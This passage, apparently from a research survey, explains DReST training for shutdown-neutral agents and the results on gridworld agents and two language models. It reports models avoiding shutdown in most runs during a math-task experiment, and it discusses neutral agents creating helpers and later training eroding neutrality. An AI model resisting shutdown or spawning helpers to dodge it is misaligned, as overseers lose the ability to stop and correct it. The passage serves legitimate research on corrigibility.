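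A better test would give models of increasing ability tasks with a clear end point and plenty of time to spare. If the more capable models finished more tasks but still stopped afterwards, that would support the idea of limited aims. If they increasingly used the spare time to gather resources or make success slightly more certain, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

Greenblatt's models are also a poor example of useful restraint, because they stopped before meeting the criteria he had given them. Designers want an agent that respects limits and also keeps working when instructed to.

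### Rewarding neutrality about when a run ends

Designers can also reward a particular kind of restraint directly. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to have no preference about how long a run lasts, but to do as well as possible in the time available. The researchers hope such an agent wouldn't resist shutdown, even if it had learned the wrong goals.

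Their reward is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same small world many times in a series, and each coin it collects earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. N is the number of earlier runs of the chosen length, i is the current run's position in the series, and k is the number of possible lengths. If the agent had chosen every length equally often, N would equal (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be 1.

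The researchers set λ to 0.9. Suppose the agent has finished ten runs, eight long and two short. If the next run is long, its reward is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it is short, its reward is multiplied by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't tell one run from another. Its best policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability. The researchers proved that any policy that maximizes expected reward is perfectly neutral and perfectly useful by their definitions.

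*Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice between run lengths, which ranges from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. *Usefulness* is the average share the agent collects of the coins available in a run of the chosen length.

In the main test world, a run ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 runs each.

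| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin whether or not they pressed it. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents did.

In another environment, the researchers left out the division by m, so one length could earn more reward than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. A neutrality of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time.

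Neutrality differs from laziness. A lazy agent might always choose the short run and take a nearby coin worth 1 instead of the coin worth 2, scoring 0 for neutrality and 0.5 for usefulness. The researchers avoided training a preference for short runs because a capable agent with that preference might misbehave to get itself shut down.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that, under further conditions, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths will not sacrifice anything to make one length more likely. The researchers compare an agent that did to someone who freely decides to flip a coin and then spends money to bias it. If resisting shutdown always requires some sacrifice, a neutral agent won't resist, even if it chooses run lengths at random. But the proof covers a capable agent only if it meets these conditions, and success in a small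 world with four possible moves doesn't show that it would.

### Tests on neural networks and language models

The agents in the first study used a table of action probabilities for each situation rather than a neural network. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) extended the work to neural networks and tested them in worlds they hadn't trained in. They scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Their usefulness was higher than that of agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11% when both were trained with PPO and by 18% with another policy-gradient method. The ordinary agents had done better in the training worlds, so the researchers suspect that random choices helped prevent overfitting.

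They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On new kinds of task, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the bad options.

A harder test let the models give up points to make a longer run more likely. Suppose a short run earns 10 points and a long run 20, each with a 50% chance, for an average of 15. The trade might raise the chance of a long run to 90% but lower the scores to 9 and 18. The average would rise to 17.1, although the agent would score less at each length. A model that maximizes its average score would make the trade, but a neutral one wouldn't.

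Training never included such choices, but it reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards.

Llama's result is less convincing than Qwen's, because Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length. It may have partly learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown. The tests measured the probabilities the models gave to written options, not what an agent would do during a real task.

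### The cost of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the definition of usefulness hides a loss of performance. In the main test world, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 3 points each time, while a neutral agent averages 2.5, yet both can have a usefulness of 1. If the long run offered 100 points and the short run 1, the neutral agent would average only 50.5.

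Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but the researchers have not yet tested this. In real work, agents rarely choose directly how long a run lasts, so they might lose less than agents did in the small worlds.

Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary, since an agent could prefer to keep working but stop when asked. He discusses an experiment in which 13 models learned, while solving math problems, that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Instructions can therefore greatly reduce shutdown avoidance without neutrality training,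 although these tests involved no serious danger and the models had little to gain by disobeying.

### What could undo the training

Neutrality doesn't solve the delegation problem by itself. The DReST researchers accept that a neutral agent would create helpers if they improved its results at every run length. They reply that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that the agent would have to train a helper to make it non-neutral. This reply is weaker if the agent can use another company's model, which may not be neutral. They add that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources on hiding its helpers to delay shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing them.

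Later training could also remove the neutrality. Both studies tested agents after DReST training, but neither then trained them on an ordinary reward that favoured long runs. A policy gradient changes a two-way choice fastest when the odds are even, so a neutral agent could change quickly. If long runs earned one point more than short ones, the probability of choosing them would, by the two-action equation, take about 13 units of training time to rise from 50% to 90%, compared with 108 to rise from 1% to 50%.

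A developer who wants neutrality to last would therefore probably have to keep rewarding it whenever later training involves a choice of run length. Thornley and colleagues point out that trainers can attach the DReST factor to any reward, and that neutrality is simple and easy to check because trainers can observe how long each run lasts. This makes neutrality a more promising target than a general limit on effort, but a company would have to accept the loss in performance each time it trained the agent.
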